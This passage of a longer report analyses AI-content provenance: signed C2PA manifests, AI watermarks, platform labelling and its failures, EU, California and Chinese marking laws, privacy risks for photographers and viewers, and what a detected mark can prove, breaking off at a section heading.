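Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info". It acknowledged that retouching tools had added AI signals to files with only minor changes, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The new wording is no longer false, but it is less informative, because it could appear on both a generated image of a flood and a real photograph of one with a speck removed.

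Instagram now puts some labels only in the post's description. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were visible without opening the description, compared with 82% on YouTube and all on TikTok and X. Moving the notice for light retouching into the description is a sensible response to the photographers' complaint, but if Instagram misjudges how much AI contributed, it could also hide the notice for a fully generated picture.

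Few viewers click a label for more detail. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports more than 1 trillion views of the "AI info" label on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024, and more than 60 million clicks or similar actions. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, so many viewers may not have noticed it. Still, a manifest's edit history won't reach many viewers if they have to click to see it.

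### Penalties and appeals

A wrong label has had more serious consequences since 2 December 2026, when Instagram began removing realistic AI content from its recommendations if the creator hadn't labelled it, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators request a review. Facebook has a similar rule and restricts the whole profile of people who repeatedly fail to label their posts, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026).

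If Instagram mistakes a photographer's genuine picture for AI, the picture could lose most of its potential audience while the photographer waits for a review. When Gao and colleagues studied platform policies, only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal for human-made work mislabelled as AI, so Meta's review process is an improvement. But someone who removes the marks from a generated picture is less likely to face the penalty than someone who leaves them in and forgets to add a label.

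In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, creators can change the label if they think it is wrong. They can't remove it if they used YouTube's own AI tools, or if C2PA metadata records that the video is entirely AI-generated.

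Combining the methods this way is reasonable because a signed record that a video is AI-generated is much stronger evidence than a classifier's guess. But it also gives a dishonest creator a reason to delete the manifest before uploading, because the creator could then remove the label that YouTube might still add after detecting the AI content. YouTube also moved its labels for realistic AI content to below the player on long videos and onto the picture on short ones, which fixes the problem the Post found with hidden notices.

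*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X was testing automatic detection and labels for AI content in November 2026. X doesn't explain how it detects this content.

### A notice for camera footage

YouTube also uses signed provenance to identify footage that came from a camera. If the record qualifies, the expanded description includes the notice "Captured with a camera". PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* explains that the creator has to record the video with a tool that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard, and every later program has to preserve the record. The video doesn't qualify if an edit breaks the chain or if it is saved somewhere that doesn't support the standard.

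A news crew that films a real flood could lose YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice by trimming the video in a program that doesn't support signed provenance, so viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing notice. Viewers also have to open the video's description to find the notice, whereas YouTube now displays its AI labels prominently.

### TikTok's own watermark

TikTok adds its own watermark because it can't rely on manifests surviving outside its service. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) describes an invisible watermark for videos made with TikTok's AI tools and videos uploaded with Content Credentials. If someone posts the flood video with its manifest intact, TikTok can read the manifest and add the watermark to the pixels. If another user saves the video, edits it elsewhere and reposts it without any metadata, TikTok may still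 recognise it from the watermark.

Only TikTok can read this watermark, so it doesn't help other platforms that receive the same video. For videos from outside TikTok, the company adds the watermark only when it finds Content Credentials. The watermark would therefore not help with the OpenAI files that TikTok missed in September if the company failed to read their manifests.

TikTok said in November 2025 that its methods had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026 the figure was over 3 billion pieces of content, according to C2PA (2026). Both totals include labels that creators added themselves, and the second may count images as well as videos. Neither total measures how much AI content TikTok missed, so both are compatible with the low rates in the audits.

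### Services that keep the credentials

Losing the manifest is a choice platforms make in their software, and other services have shown that platforms can avoid it. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test of four platforms, only TikTok consistently put its own AI labels into downloaded files, both in ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. If someone posts such a file elsewhere, the next platform can read TikTok's mark even though most of the original marks are gone.

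News sites face the same problem with their own pictures. Many use a content delivery network, a company whose servers keep copies of a site's files close to its readers and can resize pictures for different screens. A newspaper could use a signing camera and a compatible editing program and still lose the record when the network resizes the picture. On 3 February 2025, Cloudflare introduced an option to preserve Content Credentials through resizing (Cloudflare, 2025), but the site's owner has to choose it (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*).

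The default matters because many site owners have probably never heard of Content Credentials. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Preserve Content Credentials*, its image service always discards existing credentials when the setting is off. If two newspapers receive the same signed picture of the flood from a photographer and only one has turned the setting on, only that newspaper's readers can check the picture's record.

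## Who has reason to adopt each method, and what the law now requires

When a company pays to adopt signed provenance, the benefit often depends on what others do. A newspaper that turns on Cloudflare's setting, for example, gains little unless its photographers sign their pictures and its readers check the records. An AI provider can watermark its output without anyone's help, but customers who dislike the mark can switch to a rival that doesn't use one. Lawmakers in the EU, California and China have tried to solve both problems by making marks compulsory.

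### What each party gains and pays

Both methods are cheap for an AI provider to run. Signing takes a certificate and some engineering, and it drives few customers away because anyone who dislikes the record can remove it by taking a screenshot. Watermarking takes little computing. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's text watermark adds no delay, no extra tokens and no change in price. The larger cost is lost business, because a watermark that survives copying can reveal AI use that a customer wanted to keep private. In return, the provider can recognise its own output, which helps it keep that output out of training data or rebut a false claim that its model made a picture. Fábrega and colleagues suspect that providers will mostly see disclosure as discouraging people from using their tools.

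A camera maker can sell signing as a feature, as Sony does, but it then has to protect the keys, run a certificate service and publicly take the blame when something fails, as Nikon did. Watermarking offers camera makers much less. A watermark could help people find a lost manifest, but it would alter the pixels of a picture marketed as unaltered.

The maker of an editing program bears the cost of supporting signed provenance, but the benefit goes mostly to other people. If the program drops a manifest, the photographer and the viewer lose the provenance record, and the company may never hear about it. If the program records every edit, customers' photos may be labeled as AI after an edit as small as removing a speck, as happened to Photoshop users on Instagram. Adobe has more reason than most to accept that risk because it sells to professionals who want credit for their work, while the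 maker of a free cropping app has almost none. If a program also generates content, its maker faces the same choice about watermarks as any other AI provider.

A platform that reads manifests gets better evidence than a classifier's estimate, but it has to keep its software up to date and deal with complaints about labels. Keeping a 4,213-byte manifest also adds about 4% to the size of a 100-kilobyte picture, which becomes expensive over billions of views. The platform also needs another company's detector to read a watermark.

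Publishers gain most from signing their own photographs, because readers can then tell them from imitations that use the publisher's name. Signing mainly takes staff time, since every tool between the photographer and the website has to preserve the record. Publishers encounter watermarks through the AI tools their staff use. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that editors in the EU may now receive watermarked text from ChatGPT, while publishers that use OpenAI's developer interface can decide whether to watermark their text.

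Ordinary users want different things as readers and as writers. Someone who reads the flood account would like to know whether AI wrote it, but may not want their employer to know that AI wrote most of last week's report.

### Why companies wait for each other

Every company that handles a photograph has a reason to let the others adopt signed provenance first, because readers can check the photographer's credential only if all of them support it. The camera has to create the credential, and the editing program, the publisher's website and the platform each have to preserve it. If each of the four does its part half the time, independently of the others, about 6% of pictures arrive with a usable record. If camera makers then did their part every time, the total would rise to only 12.5%. If the other three already did their part 90% of the time, the same improvement by camera makers would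 raise the total from 36% to 73%.

A small group can avoid this problem. For example, a news agency that supplies the cameras, chooses the editing program and checks the pictures itself gets the full benefit even if the public never sees a credential. This is probably why Sony, Nikon and Canon all started with news organisations.

A watermark doesn't need such a chain, because the provider's own detector works from the first day, but a provider that adds watermarks may lose work to a competitor that doesn't. For example, two providers might have 100 customers each, and 30 of each provider's customers might move half their work to the rival if only their own provider added watermarks. The table shows how much work the first provider would have, with its starting amount set to 100.

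| | Rival adds watermarks | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Provider adds watermarks | 100 | 85 |
| Provider doesn't | 115 | 100 |

An AI provider gets more business if it leaves out the watermark, whether or not its rival adds one. But if both add it, neither loses business to the other. A law that binds both companies removes the reason to leave it out, except where customers can switch to a product the law doesn't cover.

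### OpenAI's delay and reversal

OpenAI spent years deciding whether to release its text watermark. It had a working prototype in November 2022. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated the project for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the report at length. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the Journal. According to the report, employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

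Willison (2024) quotes two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

That 30% is a poor forecast of lost business, because people often don't do what they say in surveys, and those who use a product less may not leave it. The question also described OpenAI acting alone, so the answers don't show how users would react to a rule covering every provider. Willison concluded that, with several capable models available, a single company that adds watermarks puts itself at a competitive disadvantage without stopping anyone determined to cheat.

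Some people avoid watermarks for reasons other than cheating. A commenter on Daily Nous describes a good government report that readers would reject if they knew AI had helped to write it. Another commenter replies that this is a reason for the watermark, since those readers are being denied something they care about. The reply is persuasive when AI wrote the report, but less so when AI only corrected the grammar and readers can't tell from the mark which of the two it did.

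In a 4 August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had put images, video and audio first because they were widely considered riskier. This public explanation didn't mention losing users. OpenAI described the text watermark as highly accurate but easy to defeat. A user could translate or reword the text, or ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language. It was looking into signed metadata for text instead, partly because a signature produces no false positives.

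None of these serious objections had been resolved by October 2026, when OpenAI released textGrain with test results that showed how quickly editing weakens it. But the law had changed, and in an update to its provenance announcement the company said it was extending the work to text "to comply with the EU AI Act".

The release fits this explanation. In the EU, where the law requires marking, eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex get the watermark on every plan. Elsewhere, it is off by default, though customers of the developer interface can switch it on for some models. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying it is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and the company hasn't said whether it ever will.

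Other companies chose differently under similar commercial pressure. Google watermarked Gemini's text before any EU duty applied. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere, and users can't turn the watermark off. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Anthropic disclosed this in a help page update, without a product announcement, and sees that as a sign of compliance more than of a new feature. Outside the EU, Claude users who dislike watermarks can now switch to ChatGPT, so usage figures from before and after August 2026 would test the fear behind OpenAI's delay much better than the 2023 survey did.

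### What Article 50 requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers (people and organisations that use an AI system professionally). Under Article 50(2), providers must ensure that generated text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, allowing for cost and the type of content. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter what the user supplied, are exempt. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

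Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for this exemption. A newspaper that checks and publishes the AI-written flood account therefore does not have to label it, although the text may still carry the provider's watermark.

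The Act doesn't name a technology. That detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign commit to its mandatory measures. The code specifies two layers, on the premise that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content.

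| Content | Signed metadata | Imperceptible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata | Required | Required, unless very short |
| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens | Not required | Required |
| Very short free-form text | Not required | Not required |

The code also allows a single layer for a physical product that is mainly instructive and keeps its output inside a closed environment, which might cover a talking toy that teaches vocabulary. Providers may replace the two layers with another technique, even a single one, if they can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

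The watermarking requirement exempts text of 200 tokens or fewer, which is about 150 words. A 280-character post has about 65 tokens, so an AI system that writes thousands of short posts need not watermark any of them. The exemption makes technical sense, because a watermark in so little text would be very unreliable, but it covers a common form of text on social media.

IPTC (2026) observes that the code never mentions C2PA, but that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. The code requires a timestamp wherever the system has access to the time, but C2PA makes timestamps optional, so a provider can follow the C2PA specification and still not comply with the code.

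### Detectors, signatories and deadlines

Providers that sign the code must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a fair fee if detection is expensive to run. Regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free access with no volume limits. For free-form text, the code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts because the results may be less reliable, so OpenAI's restrictions on its text detector are compatible with the code.

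By 2 February 2027, the signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can route queries through a standard interface, embed a public signpost that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use a comparable method. People would then no longer have to try each signatory's detector in turn.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and 266 had signed by 18 November. Only 103 of these signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe or Luma.

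Signing the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way, may have to compare its methods with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Most companies therefore have a good reason to sign, since they have to mark AI-generated content either way.

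The duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, though Freshfields notes that the extension covers only providers' marking, not deployers' labels. Nobody has to mark content they released before August.

In a study published in March 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and the required deepfake labelling in nine (18%). In the September 2026 test of ten AI tools, 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable marks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later test used fewer and better-known tools, and small providers with little to lose may still lag. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the law, or the prospect of it, changed what the major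 providers do.

### How California and China differ

The EU rules do little about platforms, where the audits found so many failures. Article 50 places duties on those who make AI systems or use them professionally, and a platform that only hosts a post need not read the mark in it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists labels for deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may have to take against systemic risks. California and China both regulate platforms directly.

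| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable mark; the code asks for two layers | Provider, system, time and a unique identifier | Metadata with the provider and a content number; watermarks encouraged |
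| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers offer users the option | Providers add one where content could mislead the public |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 to read marks | Read and show provenance data from 2027 | Check metadata and label posts |

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025. Its requirements for providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users include offering a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in the state must let users include such data in what they record. The law therefore addresses the coordination problem by placing duties on providers, platforms and device makers. It doesn't cover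 text, so it gives OpenAI no reason to watermark ChatGPT's answers.

China's labelling measures have platforms use one of three labels, depending on how certain it is that a post is AI-generated. If a platform finds the metadata, it labels the post as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the use of AI, the label says that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected. This distinction is useful because it shows viewers how strong the evidence is, which Instagram's "AI info" label doesn't do.

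The Chinese rules don't require signed metadata, so they rely on a ban on removing or falsifying marks, whereas C2PA relies on cryptography. They also create a compatibility problem, because a provider that sells worldwide may have to write several marks into every file. Kling put the "AIGC" field prescribed by China's national standard in its files, and Western platforms mostly ignored it.

### Where open-weight models fit

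The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Article 50 fits such models awkwardly because it binds the provider of an AI system, and the weights are only one component of a system. A company that builds an image app on downloaded weights is the provider and must mark the app's output, even if the model came without a watermark. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50.

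Developers who publish only the weights can sign the code voluntarily. The code encourages them to make marking easier for companies that build on their models, but doesn't require it. In its comments on the second draft, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models, but Freshfields describes the final text as softer on model-level marking.

Stronger requirements would be technically hard to apply to people who run models at home, because text watermarks like Claude's and Gemini's depend on software outside the weights, which those people can replace. Google has published its text watermark as open source, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. This saves work for app makers who want to comply, but it doesn't prevent others from leaving the watermark out.

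Signing on a home computer is difficult too. The code requires providers to keep their private keys confidential, except where the software runs somewhere that makes this impossible, such as the user's own machine. The exception is realistic, because a determined user can extract a key that comes with the software. For the same reason, a signature from a locally run program deserves much less trust than one from a provider's server.

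The largest gap concerns private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes the flood picture at home with a model that doesn't mark its output, then posts it as news, may have no duty under Article 50 to mark or label it, though laws on fraud or defamation may still apply. China's measures do cover this person, since they require anyone who posts AI-generated content to declare it, whichever tool they used. But that rule depends on people being honest, and someone trying to deceive has a strong reason to break it.

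California regulates how models are distributed. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the hidden disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. From 2027, websites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly distribute a system that doesn't add the disclosures. This could make models that don't add disclosures harder to find on the main sites, but the law can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or stop sites beyond California's reach from hosting such models.

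## What each method reveals about people

What a mark discloses about the people who create and check content matters more when the law requires marking. Suppose a photographer wants to anonymously publish a picture she took of police officers beating a passenger at a station. A signed record from her camera would help people believe the picture, but it could also help the police find her.

### What a manifest can contain

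*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, describes the data, much of it optional, that products built on the C2PA standard can record.

| Information | Examples | Status in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Make and model of the camera and lens | Optional |
| Time | When someone took or edited the picture | Optional |
| Place | Latitude, longitude and altitude | Optional |
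| Software | The program that made an edit | Optional for each edit |
| Edit history | Crops, colour changes, deletions | At least one action required |
| Signer | The certificate of a company or device | Required |

A manifest can also include a depth map of the scene or the address of the creator's cryptocurrency wallet. Viewers usually see only a short summary, but anyone with the file can read the rest.

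Data that seem harmless can identify someone when combined. If only one reporter in the city owns a particular model of Leica, the camera's model and the time of the picture may be enough to identify that reporter.

An early version of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, stated that creators and publishers always control what a manifest includes. In a later version, C2PA only strongly encourages product makers to give them that control. The newer wording is more realistic, because C2PA (2025) concedes that it doesn't define how companies implement the specification.

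### Deleting part of the record

If the camera has already recorded the station's coordinates, the photographer can redact them. Her editing program deletes the assertion that contains them and can add a new one with only the camera details. It then signs an update manifest, which is used for changes to the record that don't alter the picture. The update manifest lists the deletion, so a checking tool accepts that the assertion is missing. The camera's signature stays valid because it covers the claim, which still contains the deleted assertion's hash.

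Someone who could guess the rest of the assertion could use that leftover hash to find the location, by hashing one possible location after another until the result matched. A city 10 kilometres square has 100 million one-metre squares, and a laptop could try them all in about a minute. Software can prevent this by adding random data to the assertion before hashing it.

Redaction also leaves a visible trace. C2PA acknowledges that viewers can see that data was removed and, if the assertion's label remains, what kind of data it was. This helps an editor judge whether the deletion was reasonable, but it also lets the police infer that the photographer had something to hide. If she blurred the passenger's face, she should also check for a thumbnail of the earlier version, which might show the face unblurred.

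Other copies of a manifest may survive redaction. If the creator stored the full version in an online repository before redacting it, a watermark in the picture could lead a viewer to it. C2PA therefore recommends that repositories let creators delete manifests or block public searches for them. It also advises against storing manifests on a blockchain, where nobody can delete them. The Pixel 10 avoids some of these steps by leaving location coordinates outside the hash, which makes them easy to delete but also lets other people falsify them.

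### How a certificate can link pictures

A certificate can expose a photographer even if it doesn't contain her name. Suppose her camera signs every picture with the same key, and she posts a holiday picture under her own name and a picture of police anonymously. Both files contain the same public key, so anyone who compares them can tell that one camera took both. The Pixel 10 prevents this by using each key only once.

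The phone still needs Google to issue a certificate for each key. Requiring a user account is the usual way to prevent fraudulent requests, but it would give Google a record of who received each certificate. Google relies on its hardware checks instead, and has a policy against logging IP addresses or similar information that could tie a certificate to a user. Lynch and Hanna conclude that nobody, including Google, could use the credentials to link a person's pictures.

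Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, warns that the issuer can always recognise a certificate it issued. One-use certificates protect the photographer from other people by design, but they protect her from Google only if Google keeps no record that could link them to her phone. Paquin compares these certificates with three alternatives.

| Design | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise the certificate? | Does the current standard support it? |
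|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate the signer makes under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| One certificate per picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the certificate | No | No | Partly |

The pseudonymous certificate suits an artist who wants people to recognise a body of work without learning who made it. It wouldn't help the photographer prove that she works for a news agency. With BBS signatures, the agency could sign a credential listing her attributes, and she could derive a fresh proof for each picture that discloses only that she works there. The agency couldn't tell who had signed, so no court or government could force it to identify her.

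### What a revocation check gives away

Viewers can lose privacy too. To find out whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, a checking tool can send a query over the internet. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) explains that the query identifies the certificate and that the server answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The server also receives the IP address the query came from.

Website certificates have the same problem. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, shut down the service that browsers used to check whether its certificates were still valid in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons. According to Let's Encrypt's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025), each check showed the issuer which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Even an issuer that chose not to keep this information could retain it by accident or because the law required it.

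For signed pictures, one-use certificates make the leak worse. When a camera's certificate covers thousands of pictures, a query shows only that someone is looking at one of them, but a query about a one-use certificate identifies the picture. One-use certificates protect the photographer, but they can expose anyone who checks her work with a tool that makes online queries.

A downloaded revocation list avoids most of this. The issuer publishes a signed list of every certificate it has revoked, and the tool searches the list on the viewer's computer. The issuer learns that someone downloaded the list but not which certificate they were checking.

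The list uses more data than an online query and may be out of date. *zk-X509* (2026), a paper on digital identity for blockchains, puts an online reply at about one kilobyte and a list at between 100 kilobytes and one megabyte. A tool would have to check about 1,000 pictures a day before online queries used as much data as downloading a one-megabyte list daily. Issuers typically publish a new list every 24 to 72 hours, so a tool could accept a stolen key for another day or more. One-use certificates would also make lists longer, since revoking a phone that had signed 10,000 pictures could take 10,000 entries.

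C2PA makes online queries optional to protect viewers' privacy, but it also forbids tools from using downloaded lists, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out. The ban is hard to justify on privacy grounds, because downloading a list reveals less about viewers than an online query does.

If the signer attaches a status report to the manifest, as C2PA prefers, viewers don't need to ask the issuer whether the key is still good. But this reveals information about the photographer instead of the viewer, because her device has to contact the issuer around the time she signs the picture. The attached report also can't warn viewers about a theft that the owner hasn't yet noticed, because the issuer would still report the stolen key as good. A downloaded list of revoked keys would eventually include the stolen key.

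### Watermarks that identify a model or a user

A watermark that identifies only the model reveals much less about people than one that contains a user identifier. Anthropic states that neither Claude's text watermark nor its key contains anything that could be used to recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. Outsiders don't have the key, so they have to rely on the company's statement. The Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files also contain no identifying information.

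A provider could give each user a different watermarking key, but short texts would often match the wrong user's key. In the earlier green-list example, an unmarked 200-token text had a 1 in 90,000 chance of passing as marked. If a provider tested such a text against the keys of a million users, it would expect about 11 accidental matches. At 400 tokens, the chance of any accidental match falls to about 1 in 1,000. Text watermarks that identify users are therefore impractical for social media posts but feasible for essays and reports.

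OpenAI and Google don't appear to have given an equally explicit public assurance about their marks. The 136-bit payload in Google's partner version of SynthID could hold a user identifier, since 33 bits can give everyone on Earth a different number. That isn't evidence that either company identifies users. Users can't easily find out by comparing pictures from two accounts, because Google's public detector reports only whether an image has a watermark.

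A shared watermark also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because the provider may be able to trace a user through its own records.

### What a detector sees

People have to hand over content to check it with an online detector. A journalist who receives a leaked picture and uploads it to Google's public detector gives Google a copy before publication. According to Rijo, Google deletes the upload once the result is ready but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint, for 24 hours. Someone who already had a copy of the picture might be able to use the fingerprint to confirm that it was uploaded, though the fingerprint may not be enough to reconstruct the picture. The journalist also has to sign in, which could connect the check to an account.

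A manifest avoids this problem because the journalist can check its signature and hash offline. The problem returns if the manifest is missing and the tool has to look for a stored copy. C2PA's lookup interface lets a tool send the whole picture, its web address, or only an identifier or fingerprint extracted on the user's computer. The last option discloses the least, though C2PA notes it may not always be practical. C2PA also recommends that tools tell users before querying a repository.

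Another concern is who can use a detector. Anthropic says law enforcement agencies, among other organisations, can apply to use Claude's text detector. If police tested an anonymous pamphlet, a positive result would mean that Claude had probably helped with it, but wouldn't identify the author.

### Adding a name by choice

Some creators want their names attached to their work. Early versions of the core C2PA specification supported this, but C2PA removed the feature in January 2024 to separate information about how a file was made from information about who made it. A month later, a new group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over the work on identity.

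CAWG's identity assertion is an optional addition to the manifest. A creator can prove their identity to an intermediary, called an identity claims aggregator, with evidence such as a driving licence, a professional credential or a social media account. The aggregator checks the evidence and issues a credential for one file. The credential's signature covers the file's hard binding, so the check fails if someone moves the credential to another file. This protects the creator from someone who tries to attach the creator's name to a fake.

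The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which now hosts the group, rejects the worry that identity assertions will be used for surveillance. It argues that creators have complete control over what they disclose, and that C2PA alone allows total anonymity. The claim about control is fair if products follow the design and nobody pressures the creator. The claim of total anonymity goes too far, because a reused certificate can link anonymous pictures to named ones. An aggregator may also hold documents that a pseudonymous creator wants to keep private, so the creator has to trust it to protect them.

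CAWG is also developing "identity hooks", which record that a creator was logged in when they made a file and let them attach a name later. This would help a musician prove authorship in a royalty dispute ten years after making a recording. It could endanger the photographer if police could force the company behind the login to identify the account holder.

### Pressure on journalists and dissidents

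In its own harms assessment, C2PA (2024) considers laws that force journalists to identify themselves, AI tools that require people to sign in and then put personal information in the manifest, and searches for everything recorded in a particular area. With enough manifests, the police could look for every picture taken near a particular station on a given evening.

The World Privacy Forum quotes another of C2PA's scenarios, in which a government issues signing certificates to all its citizens and uses them to persecute journalists. It also cites a technical expert who tested Content Credentials on an election observation mission. The expert warned that wider adoption would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata", because the metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner.

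C2PA replies that the standard is opt-in and requires no sensitive information. Since version 2.0, the assertions it defines can't include explicit personal information. In its guidance, C2PA asks product makers to get creators' consent and let them preview what a manifest will contain. It also proposes lobbying for laws that prevent misuse.

These are sensible protections against careless product design, but they can't stop a government from requiring identity information or a company from ignoring the guidance. C2PA's own advice to buyers also conflicts with these protections. Its 2026 deployment guide suggests asking vendors whether their tools attach credentials automatically instead of relying on individuals to turn on a setting. That makes sense for a government office that publishes AI-generated images, but it is a poor default for a phone that someone takes to a protest. Opting in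 also becomes less voluntary if platforms or readers distrust pictures without credentials.

A news organisation can take on some of a photographer's risk. She can create her own certificate and give it to a journalist she knows, who adds it to a private list of trusted signers. The journalist confirms what happened, and the organisation publishes the picture with a new manifest that contains only the organisation's details. C2PA generally discourages replacing manifests but accepts this use. Readers then rely on the newsroom's checks instead of the camera's signature, and the photographer has to trust the newsroom to protect her.

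### Proving an edit without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof could let readers keep some of the camera's evidence without seeing the private details. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the information that makes it true. Paquin cites VerITAS, a prototype by the Stanford researchers Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh, as a way to do this for edited pictures.

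Suppose the photographer crops a bystander out of the signed original, O, to make the published picture, P. She wants to prove that she has an original and a camera signature, s, that meet two conditions:

s is a valid signature on the hash of O, and crop(O) = P

Her software checks both conditions and produces a proof. Readers can verify the proof with the published picture and the camera's public key, without seeing O or the bystander. Unlike with an ordinary manifest, they don't have to trust the editing program, because the proof would fail if the statement about the crop were false.

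The public key could still link the photographer's pictures to one another, so a second proof would have to hide the certificate. Paquin built a prototype that proves the certificate was valid and came from a trusted issuer, while hiding its serial number and public key. The camera can sign in the usual way because the software adds the proof afterwards. Current checking tools would need changes to read the result.

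Creating a proof takes far more computing than an ordinary signature check, because the software has to show that it performed every step correctly. *zk-X509* reports that checking an online revocation reply would add about 3.9 million processor cycles with a type of key that C2PA recommends, roughly doubling the work of verifying signatures. An ordinary processor runs that many cycles in a few thousandths of a second, but proving them takes much longer.

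Proving an edit takes more computation because the proof must also cover the hash of the whole original. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so an uncompressed 30-megapixel photograph of about 90 megabytes would need 1.4 million rounds of hashing. A practical system therefore needs a way to connect the signature to the picture with less computation.

Like hard bindings, edit proofs can fail when a platform compresses the published picture again, because the picture no longer exactly matches the crop of the original. To avoid this, the proof has to allow for the compression. The software also has to define the permitted edits in advance, and a permitted edit can still mislead. A crop could remove the passenger's knife as easily as a bystander's face, and readers could not see what was missing.

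Hiding the certificate makes revocation harder too. The software can prove the certificate wasn't on the issuer's revocation list when it created the proof. But if the issuer later discovers someone stole the key, nobody can tell which anonymous pictures the thief signed.

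## What a detected mark proves and whom it holds responsible

Suppose someone posts the AI-generated picture of the flooded station with an appeal for money for victims who don't exist. Even if the police find a valid mark in the picture, they need much more evidence for a conviction. They have to show that an AI tool made the picture, which company runs the tool, which user asked for the picture, who published it, and that publishing it broke a rule. A university that suspects a student of handing in an AI-written essay has to show the same things.

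| What someone has to show | Signed manifest | Watermark | Provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool made the content | Strong evidence, if the signer is reliable | Strong for images; for text it depends on length and editing | Can confirm it, if the provider kept a copy |
| A particular company runs the tool | Identifies the signer | Points to whoever holds the key | Can confirm it |
| A particular user asked for it | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless it contains a user identifier | An account, and perhaps the prompt |
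| A particular person published it | Nothing, unless the publisher also signed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publishing it broke a rule | At most, what the tool did to the file | Nothing | The prompt may suggest what the user intended |

The marks mostly help identify the tool and the company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends manifests alongside watermarks, logging and contractual warranties. Of these, logging is the most likely to identify a user.

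### The fake flood appeal

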